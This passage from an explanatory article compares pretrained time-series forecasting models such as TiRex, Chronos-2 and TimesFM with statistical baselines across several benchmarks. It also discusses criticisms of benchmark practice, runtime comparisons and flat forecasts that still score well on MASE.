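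Wen and colleagues also question how much a high rank reveals about a model's design. PatchTST-FM is a standard neural network without special features for forecasting, yet it matched or beat more specialized models on GIFT-Eval and TIME. They attribute the model's success to its training data, its training method and the long histories it can use. Developers usually change all of these along with the design, so a benchmark can show that one complete system is better than another without showing which change was responsible.

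On TempusBench, TiRex won 75.1% of its comparisons on MASE for single series, while Chronos-2 came fifth with 66.8%. This order differs from those on fev-bench and TIME, perhaps because the data are new. But some of the results suggest faults in the software. Sundial won only 3.1% of its comparisons, compared with 29.7% for the seasonal naive forecast, although its errors on fev-bench were 25% lower than that baseline's. The classical Theta method won 21.9%, also less than the seasonal naive forecast, although its automatic version was clearly better than that baseline on fev-bench. Weak or faulty entries like these also increase the win rates of all the others.

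One of Hyndman's main complaints about research on pretrained models is that classical methods are poorly implemented. He cites a 2024 review by Christoph Bergmeir, which found that papers often compare a new model with badly tuned statistical methods or leave out the strongest combinations of them. To address this complaint on fev-bench, the statistical ensemble is a better baseline than the seasonal naive forecast used for skill scores, which a good statistical method should also beat. Chronos-2's average MASE is about 23% lower than the ensemble's, which includes a penalty for failed runs.

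Hyndman advises organizations to test models on their own data, over several past periods, instead of relying on a leaderboard. An overall score can hide poor results on the kind of series a business needs to forecast. He also recommends considering cost and speed, and describes well-implemented statistical methods as cheap and fast. In the fev-bench results, however, the pretrained model TiRex took a median of 0.2 seconds per 100 series, compared with 3.3 seconds for the statistical method AutoTheta and 149 for the statistical ensemble. The pretrained models ran on a graphics processor and the statistical methods on ordinary processors, so these times don't show which would cost less.

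The forecasts themselves are also worth checking, because Qiao and colleagues found that pretrained models often predict a nearly flat line for series with large swings and can still score well on MASE. In one example, TimesFM 2.5 had a MASE of 0.66 on a series with sharp spikes but predicted none of them.
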